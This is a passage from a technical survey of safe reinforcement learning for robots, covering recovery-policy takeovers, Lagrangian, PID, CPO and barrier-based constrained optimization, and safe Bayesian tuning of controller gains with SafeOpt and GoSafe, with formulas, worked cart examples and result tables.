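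A weight of 1/20 on each braking action could compensate, but on real robots this weight is often undefined. Motor commands are continuous, and many recovery controllers always give the same command in the same state, so they have no probability density to divide by. Recovery RL avoids this problem by using an *off-policy* algorithm, which can learn from actions that another policy chose.

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, end the learner's episode at the moment of takeover. In their method, SAILR, the backup policy continues to control the robot, but the learner's data show only a final step with a reward of −1. Any ordinary learning algorithm can use such data. A takeover occurs when

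$$Q(s,a)-Q(s,\mu)>\eta$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated risk if the robot takes action $a$ and the backup policy $\mu$ then takes over, and $Q(s,\mu)$ is the risk if the backup takes over immediately. The rule therefore measures how much risk the proposed action adds.

Wagener and colleagues prove that if the learner comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best solution to this modified problem, its risk without the backup is at most the backup's own risk plus $\varepsilon$. The backup needs to be safe only from the starting state. The price is lost reward if the best policy would itself trigger takeovers. If it does so with probability $p$, the loss is at most

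$$\frac{2p}{1-\gamma}+\varepsilon$$

for rewards between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $p=0.1$, the first term is 20, out of a maximum total reward of 100. In simulated robot tasks, SAILR caused far fewer violations during training than standard constrained methods.

Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, let the episode continue but leave the takeover steps out of the policy update:

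$$\nabla_\theta J^{\text{mix}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_t \mathbf{1}[s_t\in\mathcal R]\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big)\,r(\tau)\Big]$$

$J^{\text{mix}}$ is the expected reward of the two policies working together, $\theta$ stands for the task policy's weights, and $\mathcal R$ is the region where the task policy has control. The factor $\mathbf{1}[s_t\in\mathcal R]$ is 1 in that region and 0 during a takeover, so the task policy gets no credit for recovery actions. The episode's total reward $r(\tau)$ still includes rewards from the takeover, so the task policy is still penalized for actions that lead to a failed recovery.

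This removes the bias, but the task policy learns nothing about how to act in dangerous states. SafeExplorer therefore adds a term that trains the task policy to imitate the recovery policy only in takeovers that returned the robot to the safe region.

The experiments used three simulated robots. On one, a four-legged robot called Ant, the recovery policy often failed. Standard training caused about 37,600 falls, while SafeExplorer caused 866. Versions of Recovery RL and of Yang and colleagues' method, adapted to the same on-policy algorithm, each caused more than 50,000, which is worse than having no recovery policy. Imitating only successful rescues was crucial, as no variant without this feature reached the target reward in more than two of ten runs.

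On a simulated Go1 quadruped, SafeExplorer reduced falls from about 17,500 to 830. But training the recovery policy also caused falls, and counting these shrank the reduction from a factor of 21 to 2.8 on the Go1, and from 43 to 2.0 on Ant. Training the Go1 also took 16 million steps, which would take over nine days at 20 commands per second. Daneshmand and colleagues present the method as a better way to compute policy updates, not as ready for learning from scratch on hardware.

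### Switching too late

On the surgical robot, the critic's discount was 0.55 and the threshold was 0.05. With these settings, even an accurate critic triggers a takeover only about five steps before a violation that is certain to happen. For the cart at 1 m/s, five steps cover 0.25 m, exactly its stopping distance. At 2 m/s they cover 0.5 m, but the cart needs 1 m to stop, so a warning time that is long enough for a slow robot can be too short for a fast one.

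SRL-VIC used a discount factor of 0.65 and a risk threshold of 0.7. With these values, an accurate critic's risk estimate would exceed the threshold no earlier than the last action before a violation, so any earlier takeovers must have come from overestimated risk.

A switch can instead use a learned prediction of whether the recovery policy will succeed. *SAC-Loco* (2025), a control system for quadrupeds, trains a network to make this prediction by starting the robot in dangerous states, running the recovery policy, and recording whether it succeeds. The recovery policy takes over when the predicted chance of success falls below a threshold. The timing of the switch then reflects what the recovery policy can actually handle, as long as the training states resemble those the robot will encounter.

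Once a crash is unavoidable, SAILR's rule may leave the task policy in control because coasting adds almost no risk of a crash. This can happen with the cart at 0.2 m and 1 m/s, even though full braking would cut its impact speed by more than half.

The takeover itself can also destabilise the robot. In Yang and colleagues' simulations, the robot fell more often in a pacing task than in the catwalk task, partly because the sudden switch to the recovery policy's gait made it wobble. Daneshmand and colleagues found that training a simulated two-legged walker with poor recovery controllers caused about three times as many falls as training it without a recovery controller. They recommend measuring a recovery controller's success rate before task training begins.

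### Policies that work against each other

If an obstacle stands between a robot and its target, the task policy drives the robot toward the obstacle and the recovery policy drives it back. In *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yuan and Ren (2023) describe how a simulated robot can move back and forth at the edge of the recovery zone without ever going around the obstacle, even after training has converged.

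Their remedy is a bonus that the task policy earns in risky states:

$$b(s,a)=\alpha\,f(D(s))\,k(a,a_{\text{rec}})$$

$D(s)$ is the predicted risk, $f$ increases with that risk, and $k$ increases as the task policy's action gets closer to the recovery action. The constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The bonus trains the task policy to turn away from danger on its own, and it significantly reduced violations. Yang and colleagues' fixed one-second takeover also prevents rapid switching, but the task policy can still return to the same place when the takeover ends.

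### Relying on rescue

If takeovers don't reduce the reward, the task policy has no incentive to avoid them. Relabelling can even encourage risky proposals, because the data record them with good outcomes. Yang and colleagues therefore subtract 1 from the reward at every step under the recovery controller. Over training, the recovery controller's share of steps fell from 20% to almost zero in the energy-saving task, but only from 82.5% to 67.5% in the balancing task.

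Switching off the recovery policy shows how much the task policy depends on it. SafeExplorer's task policy for Ant still performed well alone, although it fell 90 times during the evaluation, while the policy from standard training fell 939 times. On the Go1, the task policy earned less reward without the recovery policy, which had still been active for about 5% of the steps late in training. Daneshmand and colleagues accept this dependence and keep the recovery policy permanently in the robot's controller.

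Triggering takeovers earlier makes falls less likely but leaves the task policy less room to learn. In simulation, Yang and colleagues halved the sideways speed and roll rate at which the recovery policy takes over in the catwalk task. Falls dropped from 335 to 275, but the reward decreased by more than half.

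## Constrained policy optimization and violations during training

Filters and recovery policies protect a robot by replacing individual actions. Constrained policy optimization instead changes the learning rule, so that training moves the policy toward one that meets the CMDP's safety budget. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that several well-known methods of this kind cause transient violations. The number of violations depends on how the method balances reward against cost.

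### The Lagrangian method

Lagrangian methods dominate safe reinforcement learning without a model, according to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025). They put a price on the constraint cost. The price is the *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda$, and the policy maximises

$$J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big)$$

where $J_r$ is the expected reward, $J_c$ the expected cost and $d$ the budget. After each policy update, the algorithm measures the cost and adjusts the price:

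$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_c-d)\big)$$

The algorithm raises the penalty weight $\lambda$ while the cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below. It thus searches for the weight $\lambda^*$ at which the best policy just meets the limit, so the engineer doesn't have to guess it. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) showed how hard guessing is with a simulated four-legged robot. A fixed penalty of 1 per unit of cost led to massive violations, while a penalty of 5 produced a policy that never earned any reward.

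However, the search itself causes violations. It usually starts at $\lambda=0$, where violations are free, and only measured violations can raise the price. Without the clipping at zero, $\lambda$ is simply $\eta$ times the sum of all the excess costs so far. When it reaches $\lambda^*$, that sum must be

$$\sum_k\big(J_c(\pi_k)-d\big)=\frac{\lambda^*}{\eta}$$

With $\lambda^*=4$ and $\eta=0.1$, the excess from the violating policies adds up to at least $\lambda^*/\eta=40$ units. A better network or a faster simulator would not change this bound. Clipping doesn't lower it either, because it only cancels decreases in the Lagrange multiplier.

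Suppose the cart incurs a cost of 1 for every control step in contact with the wall, the budget is one such step per episode, and each update uses 20 episodes. The 40 units then equal 800 control steps, or 40 seconds, of wall contact beyond the budget. If the untrained policy has a cost of 1.8 per episode and each unit of $\lambda$ lowers that cost by 0.2, the policy is still about 0.1 over budget after 100 updates, or 2,000 episodes.

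Starting with a high penalty weight avoids this phase but can make the policy too cautious. When Achiam and colleagues started at 1,000 in their simplest tasks, the policy met the constraint but could earn much less reward. The right weight can also change during training. In one task, the simulated four-legged robot roughly met its constraint until it learned to run at around the 350th update. Its constraint violations then rose sharply because the old weight was too low for the new behaviour.

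### Oscillation and PID control

A larger $\eta$ shortens the search for $\lambda$ but can make it overshoot. In the cart example, $\eta=5$ would be ideal because a single update takes $\lambda$ from 0 to the correct value of 4. With $\eta=8$, $\lambda$ jumps to 6.4, drops to 2.6 and rises to 4.9 before gradually settling at 4. With $\eta=10$, it alternates between 0 and 8 forever, and every other policy exceeds the budget by 0.8.

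These numbers apply when the policy adapts fully to each new value of the Lagrange multiplier. A neural network needs many updates to adapt, so overshoot can begin at a much smaller $\eta$. The multiplier rises as long as the cost is above the budget, so it peaks when the cost reaches the budget. The policy then becomes too cautious, the multiplier falls, and the cost exceeds the budget again. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this pattern as typical of a poorly tuned *integral controller*, which responds only to accumulated error.

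In their simulations of a four-legged robot, $\eta$ had a more complicated effect than in the cart example. Larger values made the cost oscillations smaller and eventually removed them. But the penalty weight then swung between extremes, presumably because it reacted strongly to every noisy measurement. The robot also earned less reward.

Their remedy is PID control, a standard engineering technique that adds a proportional and a derivative term to the integral one:

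$$\lambda=\max\Big(0,\ K_P\,(J_c-d)+K_I\,I+K_D\max\big(0,\ J_c-J_c^{\text{prev}}\big)\Big)$$

$I$ is the running sum of the excess cost, so $K_I$ plays the role of $\eta$. The proportional term raises the Lagrange multiplier as soon as the cost exceeds the budget and removes that increase as the cost falls, which damps the oscillation. The derivative term responds to a rising cost even below the budget, so it can slow the policy's approach to the limit. In simulation, proportional control removed most of the oscillation over a wide range of $K_I$ while keeping rewards fairly high.

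PID control does not remove the violations needed to find the multiplier $\lambda^*$. Once the cost has settled at the budget, the proportional and derivative terms are zero, so the integral term must supply all of $\lambda^*$. The excess cost therefore still adds up to at least $\lambda^*/K_I$ over training. However, PID control can prevent the additional excess from repeated overshoots.

Later results disagree on how well PID Lagrangian methods work. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and ordinary Lagrangian methods, even after a lot of tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that both kinds oscillate and frequently violate constraints. Its controller, which estimates and compensates for disturbances, reduced violations by up to 74%.

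### CPO and its trust region

Constrained policy optimization in the narrow sense, or CPO, is the method that Achiam and colleagues proposed. It does not carry a price over from one update to the next. Instead, it calculates the best step afresh each time:

$$\max_x\ g^{\top}x\quad\text{subject to}\quad c+b^{\top}x\le 0,\qquad \tfrac12\,x^{\top}Hx\le\delta$$

Here $x$ is the change in the network's weights, $c=J_c-d$ is the current excess cost, and $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of reward and cost. The method approximates reward and cost as linear near the current policy. This approximation is accurate only for small changes, so the last condition keeps the step inside a *trust region* of size $\delta$. The matrix $H$ measures how much a change in the weights alters the policy's action probabilities. The algorithm then shortens the step if it estimates that the new policy would break the constraint.

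Sometimes no step inside the trust region meets the budget. Suppose the policy is 0.5 over budget, $H$ is the identity matrix, and the cost falls by 2 per unit of weight change in the steepest direction. With $\delta=0.01$, the longest allowed step is $\sqrt{2\delta}\approx0.14$, which lowers the cost by only 0.28. CPO then ignores the reward and takes a recovery step that reduces the cost as fast as possible:

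$$x=-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^{\top}H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b$$

The new policy still exceeds the limit by 0.22. A robot would have to run it for another batch of episodes before the next update could bring it within the limit.

When a feasible step exists, Achiam and colleagues prove that the next policy's discounted cost is at most

$$d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

$\varepsilon$ is the largest change in expected future cost, up or down, from any state when the robot uses the new policy for one step and then returns to the old one. For $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the permitted excess is about $1{,}400\,\varepsilon$. If a crash costs 1 and the new policy raises the chance of a crash by ten percentage points in some state, $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.1. The bound then allows an excess of at least 140 crashes per episode, although an episode can contain only one.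 To guarantee an excess below 0.01, $\varepsilon$ would have to be less than about 0.000007. The bound is therefore far too loose to protect a robot. It also assumes exact averages, but the algorithm has to estimate them from a limited number of episodes.

In simulation, CPO performed much better than its bound guarantees. Achiam and colleagues tested it on a moving point, a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid. The cost quickly settled near the limit in every task, while a Lagrangian method often corrected too much or too little. In most tasks, they also added a safety margin to the cost, based on a learned prediction of whether the robot would soon enter an unsafe state.

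Other comparisons are less favourable to CPO. Stooke and colleagues cite results from Safety Gym, a simulated benchmark, in which simple Lagrangian methods matched or outperformed CPO. *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control* (2024) ran CPO with a cost limit of 0.01 and found that it was not entirely safe while learning.

### Switching between reward and cost

*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) checks before each update whether the estimated cost is within the budget plus a small tolerance. If it is, the update increases the reward. Otherwise, the update only reduces the cost. Because CRPO has no Lagrange multiplier, it returns to increasing the reward as soon as the estimated cost is acceptable, whereas a Lagrangian method has to wait for its multiplier to fall. CRPO also doesn't need a safe initial policy.

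Xu and colleagues prove that the violation shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ updates, so a tenfold reduction takes a hundred times as many updates. But this result applies to a policy drawn at random from those that passed the cost check. It excludes the policies that failed, which a robot would have had to run to measure their cost.

CRPO has had mixed results in simulation. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports high violations for CRPO in two navigation tasks where two similar methods stayed within the limit. In the benchmark *CRAX* (2026), CRPO met the cost limit in 58% of environments, and a Lagrangian method was the safest overall.

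### Barriers that act before the limit

A Lagrangian method raises the price after a violation. An interior-point method raises it beforehand, as the cost approaches the budget. Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, add a logarithm to the objective:

$$J_r(\pi)+\frac1t\log\big(d-J_c(\pi)\big)$$

The logarithm falls toward minus infinity as the cost approaches the budget. Its slope penalizes each unit of cost by $1/\big(t\,(d-J_c)\big)$. With $t=20$, this penalty is 0.1 when the cost is 0.5 below the budget, 1 when it is 0.05 below, and 4 when it is 0.0125 below. If the right penalty is 4, the policy can therefore settle just below the budget without exceeding it first. The lost reward is at most $m/t$ for $m$ constraints, or 0.05 here with one constraint. A larger $t$ reduces this loss but slows convergence, and *CSPO* (2026) notes that it also makes the gradients near the budget steeper.

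This protection requires training to begin with a safe policy, because the logarithm is undefined once the cost reaches the budget. A randomly initialised network is rarely safe. Each update must also be small enough not to jump over the barrier. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) identifies the choice of step size as the main challenge, because safe steps may be too small for fast learning.

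*Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents LB-SGD, which has rules for the step size and the number of measurements. According to the survey *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Black Box Optimization Solvers* (2025), these rules keep every policy within the constraints with high probability, provided that the first policy is safe and the method's other assumptions hold. The method needs many measurements, which take operating time on a robot. When measurements are noisy, doubling $t$ multiplies the number required in theory by 16 per update and by 64 in total, even in the simpler convex case.

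Wendl and colleagues raise a different objection, that trust-region, interior-point and related methods often neglect exploration, the active collection of the most informative data about the environment.

### How much cost builds up during training

*Saute RL* gives one of the clearer comparisons of safety costs during training rather than afterwards. In the task, a simulated car drives past hazards to a goal. The table shows each method's safety cost, including high values that may not be apparent from an average.

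| Method | Mean cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 16.8 | 53 | 73 |
| Lagrangian | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| PID Lagrangian | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Lagrangian, limiting the worst outcomes | 1.0 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

CPO and the ordinary Lagrangian method lowered the mean cost by only about 16%. PID control lowered it by 31%, but its 99th-percentile cost was higher than without any constraint. The large improvements came from methods that do more than limit the average cost. One constrains the worst outcomes, and another, Sauté, tracks the remaining safety budget, as Castellano and colleagues' controller does. Sauté's reward was only about 5% lower than the unconstrained learner's.

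The comparison comes from Sauté's developers and covers a single task. In *CRAX*, a version of Sauté met the cost limit in two environments but otherwise behaved much like an unconstrained learner.

### Constraints as terminations

Another option is to end the episode at a violation, much as SAILR does at a takeover, so that the policy loses all future reward. This can produce misleading safety scores. In the results of *OmniSafe* (2023), a software package for safe reinforcement learning, some methods of this type have a cost of exactly 25.00, the limit, because their episodes stop when the cost passes it. The score therefore reflects the stopping rule rather than a careful policy.

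Strict termination can also prevent learning. In *CaT* ("Constraints as Terminations"), Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated quadruped with more than 60 constraint terms. When any violation ended the episode, the robot learned nothing, perhaps because an untrained policy always violates some constraint and so never receives any reward.

Their method ends the episode only with a certain probability:

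$$p=\max_i\ p_i^{\max}\,\min\Big(1,\ \frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}}\Big)$$

Here, $c_i^+$ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit $i$, $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest recent excess, and $p_i^{\max}$ sets how strict the constraint is. The simulated robot keeps moving after a violation, but the algorithm multiplies the current and all later rewards by $1-p$. Suppose a joint applies 3.6 N·m against a limit of 3 N·m, the largest recent excess is 1.2 N·m, and $p_i^{\max}=0.25$. Then $p=0.25\times0.6/1.2=0.125$, which reduces those rewards by an eighth. Ten such steps in a row would reduce later rewards to about a quarter of their original value. Smaller violations reduce rewards less, so the policy can learn to correct them gradually.

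Chane-Sane and colleagues set $p_i^{\max}$ to 1 for dangerous events such as knee collisions. For most other limits, they started it at 0.05 and raised it to 0.25 during training, so the robot could break those limits more freely at first.

### Walking robots that made their mistakes in simulation

CaT and a related barrier method have both produced policies that work well on real walking robots. These policies were trained entirely in simulation. Liu and colleagues, who developed the air hockey controller, observe that most learning methods for robots are likewise trained in simulators and deployed without further training.

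Chane-Sane and colleagues trained four policies and tested them on a real Solo-12, a light quadruped whose motor torque should not exceed 3 N·m. Each policy attempted every obstacle ten times. The robot crossed stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body in 79% of attempts, and at least one joint exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. A version that also expressed the walking task as a constraint succeeded in 91% of attempts but exceeded the torque limit 1.7% of the time.

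The training settings imply that each policy took almost two billion simulated control steps before these tests. At 50 commands per second, a single physical robot would need about 15 months to take that many steps, and the random early policies would have constantly violated its limits.

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, used an interior-point method with 11 constraints on joints, body contact, gait and other aspects of walking. A random policy starts outside these limits, where the logarithm is undefined. They therefore loosen each limit while the policy violates it:

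$$d_k=\max\big(d,\ J_c(\pi_k)+\alpha d\big)$$

With $\alpha=0.02$, a policy whose cost is ten times the budget gets a temporary limit of 10.02 times the budget. The barrier pushes the cost down from there, and the limit falls with it until it reaches its intended value. The policy therefore doesn't need to start out safe, but the method gives up the main safety advantage of a barrier, which is that the policy never leaves the permitted region. Kim and colleagues accept this because they consider safe exploration unimportant in a simulator. They wanted to spend less time tuning rewards, and they needed to adjust only one reward setting to train seven different legged robots.

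Training took 1.6 billion simulated steps per robot, or about half a year of operation at 100 commands per second. Kim and colleagues then tested the policies on two real quadrupeds, which walked on slopes, stairs and loose planks. During about 25 minutes of outdoor walking, one robot stayed well within the limits that could be checked with its sensors. On average, 0.7% of its joint angles were outside the desired range, and the limit was 2.5%.

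### Running the optimizer on a real robot

A few robots have trained with a Lagrangian method from the start, including the surgical robot in the previous section, where it served as a baseline. Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, used one on a real Minitaur, a 7 kg quadruped, beginning with random network weights and no simulated data. The constraint uses the robot's tilt:

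$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min(15^\circ-|\text{pitch}|,\ 30^\circ-|\text{roll}|)\big]\ge 0$$

An upright robot has a margin of 15°, and the multiplier rises when the average margin is negative. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) explains that the safety term does not interfere with learning the task as long as the robot meets the constraint, but warns that too strict a tilt limit slows learning.

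But an average margin is weak protection. One step with the body pitched forward by 90° has a margin of −75°, which five upright steps cancel out.

On flat ground, the Minitaur learned to walk forward and backward in about 1.5 hours. Two of three training runs needed no human help, and the third needed two manual resets. Learning took 5.5 hours on a soft mattress and 4.5 hours on doormats, with 20 to 30 manual resets on these surfaces. Much of the saving in human effort came from a scheduler that always chose the walking direction leading back to the middle of the training area.

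The robot could fall without needing a manual reset, because a hand-designed controller put it back on its feet. Other measures also protected the hardware, including a low-pass filter on the motor commands. Ha and colleagues measured the constraint's effect on falls only in simulation, where the robot fell about 40 times while learning to walk, compared with more than 100 without the constraint. A fixed penalty with the best weight led to even fewer falls, but finding that weight takes repeated training runs, each of which would cause more falls on a real robot.

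## Safe Bayesian optimization of controller parameters

Many robots already have a working controller that needs only a few settings improved. These settings, called *gains*, determine, for example, how strongly a drone corrects a position error or how stiff an arm is. An engineer usually tunes them by running the robot, scoring the result and trying another setting, but a bad choice can make the robot unstable. *Bayesian optimization* automates the search by fitting a statistical model to the scores so far and using it to choose the next trial. The safe version also requires that no trial score below a fixed threshold.

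With so few parameters to learn, tens of trials can be enough. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 studies that used Bayesian optimization to tune controllers on hardware, safely or not. It dates the first hardware application in control and robotics to 2007.

If $a$ stands for the gains and $J(a)$ for the score, the problem is

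$$\max_a\ J(a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(a_n)\ge J_{\min}\ \text{ for every trial } n$$

The goal is a probability of at least $1-\delta$ that the whole run, and not just a single trial, contains no violation.

### Gaussian processes and kernels

The statistical model is usually a *Gaussian process*. Here it predicts the score of a whole trial with an untested setting, rather than the robot's motion. Its main ingredient is the *kernel*, a function that specifies how closely the scores of two settings should be related. A common choice is

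$$k(a,a')=\sigma_f^2\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(a-a')^2}{2\ell^2}\Big)$$

The constant $\sigma_f$ is the expected size of the scores. The *length scale* $\ell$ determines how far apart two settings can be before the score of one reveals little about the other. After $n$ trials with scores $y$, the predicted mean and variance are

$$\mu(a)=k_a^{\top}(K+\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 I)^{-1}y,\qquad \sigma^2(a)=k(a,a)-k_a^{\top}(K+\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 I)^{-1}k_a$$

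The matrix $K$ contains the kernel values between all pairs of tested settings, and the vector $k_a$ contains the kernel values between $a$ and each tested setting. The standard deviation $\sigma(a)$ is small near tested settings and grows to $\sigma_f$ far from them.

The scores $y$ do not appear in the formula for the variance, so a surprisingly bad trial lowers the predicted mean nearby but does not widen the error bars unless the user adjusts the kernel.

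### SafeOpt step by step

Sui and colleagues introduced the standard algorithm, SafeOpt, in 2015. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, adapted it for the first test on a real robot. Their version works as follows:

1. Start from a setting that is known to be safe, even if it performs poorly.
2. Compute a lower bound $l(a)=\mu(a)-\beta\,\sigma(a)$ and an upper bound $u(a)=\mu(a)+\beta\,\sigma(a)$ for every setting on a grid. The factor $\beta$ sets the width of the error bars.
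3. Keep the settings with $l(a)\ge J_{\min}$. These form the current safe set.
4. Mark the possible optima, which are the safe settings whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound.
5. Mark the *expanders*. A safe setting is an expander if a score equal to its upper bound would add at least one new setting to the safe set.
6. Test the most uncertain of the marked settings, add its score to the data, and return to step 2.

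Suppose the cart's position controller has a single gain, chosen from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.1. We score each trial by how quickly and smoothly the cart parks, and any score below 0 is unsafe. We use a kernel with $\sigma_f=1$ and $\ell=1$, set $\beta=2$, and ignore measurement noise.

A gain of 1 is known to be safe and scores 1.0. At 1.4, the model predicts a score of 0.92 with a standard deviation of 0.38, so the lower bound is 0.15. At 1.5, it is −0.06. The safe set therefore runs from 0.6 to 1.4, and its two ends are equally uncertain. Suppose SafeOpt tests 1.4 and the score is 1.3. The predictions are now:

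| Gain | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.27 | −0.04 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1.8 | 1.37 | 0.20 | 0.97 |
| 2.2 | 1.19 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| 2.3 | 1.12 | 0.57 | −0.01 |

The safe set has grown on only one side, to 2.2. Gains below 1.4 can no longer be optimal, since the upper bounds on their scores are all below 1.3. SafeOpt next tests 2.2, the most uncertain setting. If the score is 0.8, the safe set extends to 2.5, and the predicted score peaks at a gain of about 1.5.

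The threshold has to be lower than the score of the first setting. If it were 1.0 in this example, no neighbouring gain would qualify and the search could not begin.

### Tuning a quadrotor

Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned two gains of a real quadrotor's position controller, which set its response to position error and to speed. In each five-second trial, the quadrotor had to move one metre sideways. The score combined tracking error and control effort. They used a grid of 10,000 candidate gain combinations and deliberately included some that would certainly cause a crash.

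None of the 30 trials scored below the threshold, and the final controller moved the quadrotor quickly and smoothly to its target. Ordinary Bayesian optimization would have started with the setting the model was least certain about, which was unstable.

But a low score is only an indirect sign of danger. A drone could track its target well and still fly too close to a wall. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) therefore models each safety constraint separately from performance. A setting counts as safe only if the lower bound for every constraint is high enough.

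### Reaching separate safe regions

SafeOpt can only extend the safe set it starts with. If the cart were unsafe at gains between 2.1 and 2.6 but performed best at 2.8, SafeOpt could not find that optimum without testing an unsafe gain. It also treats each trial as a single event, so it cannot intervene when a trial starts to go wrong.

*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco, et al., 2021) solves both problems by monitoring the robot during the trial. It first runs SafeOpt, then starts trials from different states to learn where a known controller can still rescue the robot. Finally, it tests gains outside the safe set and switches to a backup controller when the robot reaches the edge of the region from which rescue is possible.

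The researchers tested the algorithm on a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a motor balances by swinging a horizontal arm. The algorithm tuned two gains, using 20 trials for SafeOpt and 100 trials to learn the rescue region. In the global search that followed, most trials triggered the backup controller, but the algorithm eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller. The pole never dropped, even when the researchers repeated the whole procedure.

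A standard method that discourages unsafe trials without forbidding them found a similar controller after 28 trials with 10 failures in one run, and after 18 trials with 7 failures in another. Avoiding those failures on this pendulum therefore took more than 100 extra trials. The extra trials may be worthwhile for an expensive robot but not for one that can survive a fall.

GoSafe has to explore a grid of robot states, which is impractical for more than about three state dimensions. Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2022), in *GoSafeOpt*, avoid this by recording every state that the robot passes through in a safe trial. If the robot reaches one of these states again, the gains from that trial can bring it safely to the end. While testing unknown gains, the robot keeps going only if some recorded state $x_s$, with gains $a_s$, satisfies

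$$l(a_s)\ \ge\ L_x\big(\|x-x_s\|+\Xi\big)$$

for every constraint. Here $x$ is the current state, $L_x$ limits how quickly the safety margin can change with the state, and $\Xi$ is the furthest the state can move between two measurements. Suppose an arm is certain to stay at least 10 cm from a wall with the recorded gains, the margin changes by at most 1 cm per centimetre of movement, and the arm can move 2 cm between measurements. Considering position alone, it may then stray up to 8 cm from the recorded path before the backup takes over.

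A backup controller works only for constraints on the worst moment of a trial, such as the smallest distance to a wall, because it cannot undo effects that have already accumulated, such as motor wear.

Sukhija and colleagues tuned three stiffness factors on a real Franka arm for following a path near a wall. Neither GoSafeOpt nor a variant of SafeOpt violated the constraint in three runs of 50 trials each. GoSafeOpt found a better controller, which was stiffer along the path than the manufacturer's default. In one simulated task, an average of 99.9% of GoSafeOpt's trials were safe, and the few failures came from the SafeOpt stage rather than the global search.

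### Tuning a walking robot

*Tuning Legged Locomotion Controllers via Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Widmer, Kang et al., 2023) applied GoSafeOpt to a Unitree Go1 quadruped. A conventional controller planned the motion and computed joint torques from a simplified model of the robot. On hardware, those torques alone did not produce the intended motion, so the controller also corrected errors in joint angle and speed. GoSafeOpt tuned six parameters of this correction, starting from rough values an engineer had set by hand.

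The best controller gains depend on the gait. Widmer and colleagues therefore gave the Gaussian process five numbers that describe the gait, such as the share of each stride during which a foot is on the ground, so data from trotting could help tune the gains for a crawl. On the real robot, the method found good gains for both gaits in 50 learning steps without an unsafe interaction. The model also produced reasonable gains for two gaits it had not been trained on.

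The hardware results so far are:

| Robot | Parameters | Trials | What counted as a violation | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 2 | 30 | Score below the threshold | 0 |
| Furuta pendulum | 2 | 120, plus the global search | Pole or arm more than 90° from its central position | 0 |
| Franka arm | 3 | 3 runs of 50 | Too close to the wall | 0 |
| Go1 quadruped | 6 | 50 | Joint tracking error above a limit | 0 |

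These are small samples. If every trial carries the same independent risk of a violation, 30 trials without one are compatible with a risk of almost 10% per trial, and 150 trials with a risk of about 2%.

### The dispute over the complexity bound

The safety guarantee requires $\beta$ to be large enough for the true score to stay within the error bars everywhere. One valid choice is

$$\beta=B+\frac{R}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}}\sqrt{2\ln\Big(\frac1\delta\,\det\big(I+K/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2\big)\Big)}$$

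The second term accounts for measurement noise, and $R$ bounds the spread of that noise. The difficult part is $B$, an upper bound on the *norm* of the unknown score function in the kernel's function space. This norm measures complexity and is larger for functions that vary strongly over short distances.

In the cart example there is no noise, so $\beta$ should be at least as large as the norm. Suppose the cart starts to oscillate at high gains and its true score at a gain of 2.2 is −0.1. SafeOpt then causes a violation in its third trial, although it had calculated a lower bound of 0.20 for that score. Any function that passes through the first two scores and −0.1 has a norm of at least 3.0, so $\beta=2$ was too small, but nothing in the first two scores indicated this.

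Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, argue that users cannot avoid this problem, because nobody knows how to derive the norm from ordinary engineering knowledge. To their knowledge, every earlier implementation used a rule of thumb instead of a valid bound. For example, $\beta$ was 2 in the quadrotor study and 3 in GoSafe. With such a choice, the guarantee no longer holds, even if the algorithm happens to work.

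Fiedler and colleagues measured the consequences on 100 artificial functions of one variable, each with a norm of 10. They ran each algorithm 10,000 times per function, with 20 trials per run. The table also includes LoSBO, the replacement they propose. Final performance is the algorithm's improvement above the threshold as a share of the possible improvement above it.

| Setting | Runs with a violation | Same, for the worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final performance |
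|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta=2$ | 4.0% | 28.6% | 1.9% | 88.8% |
| Norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 0.9% | 13.4% | 3.2% | 88.8% |
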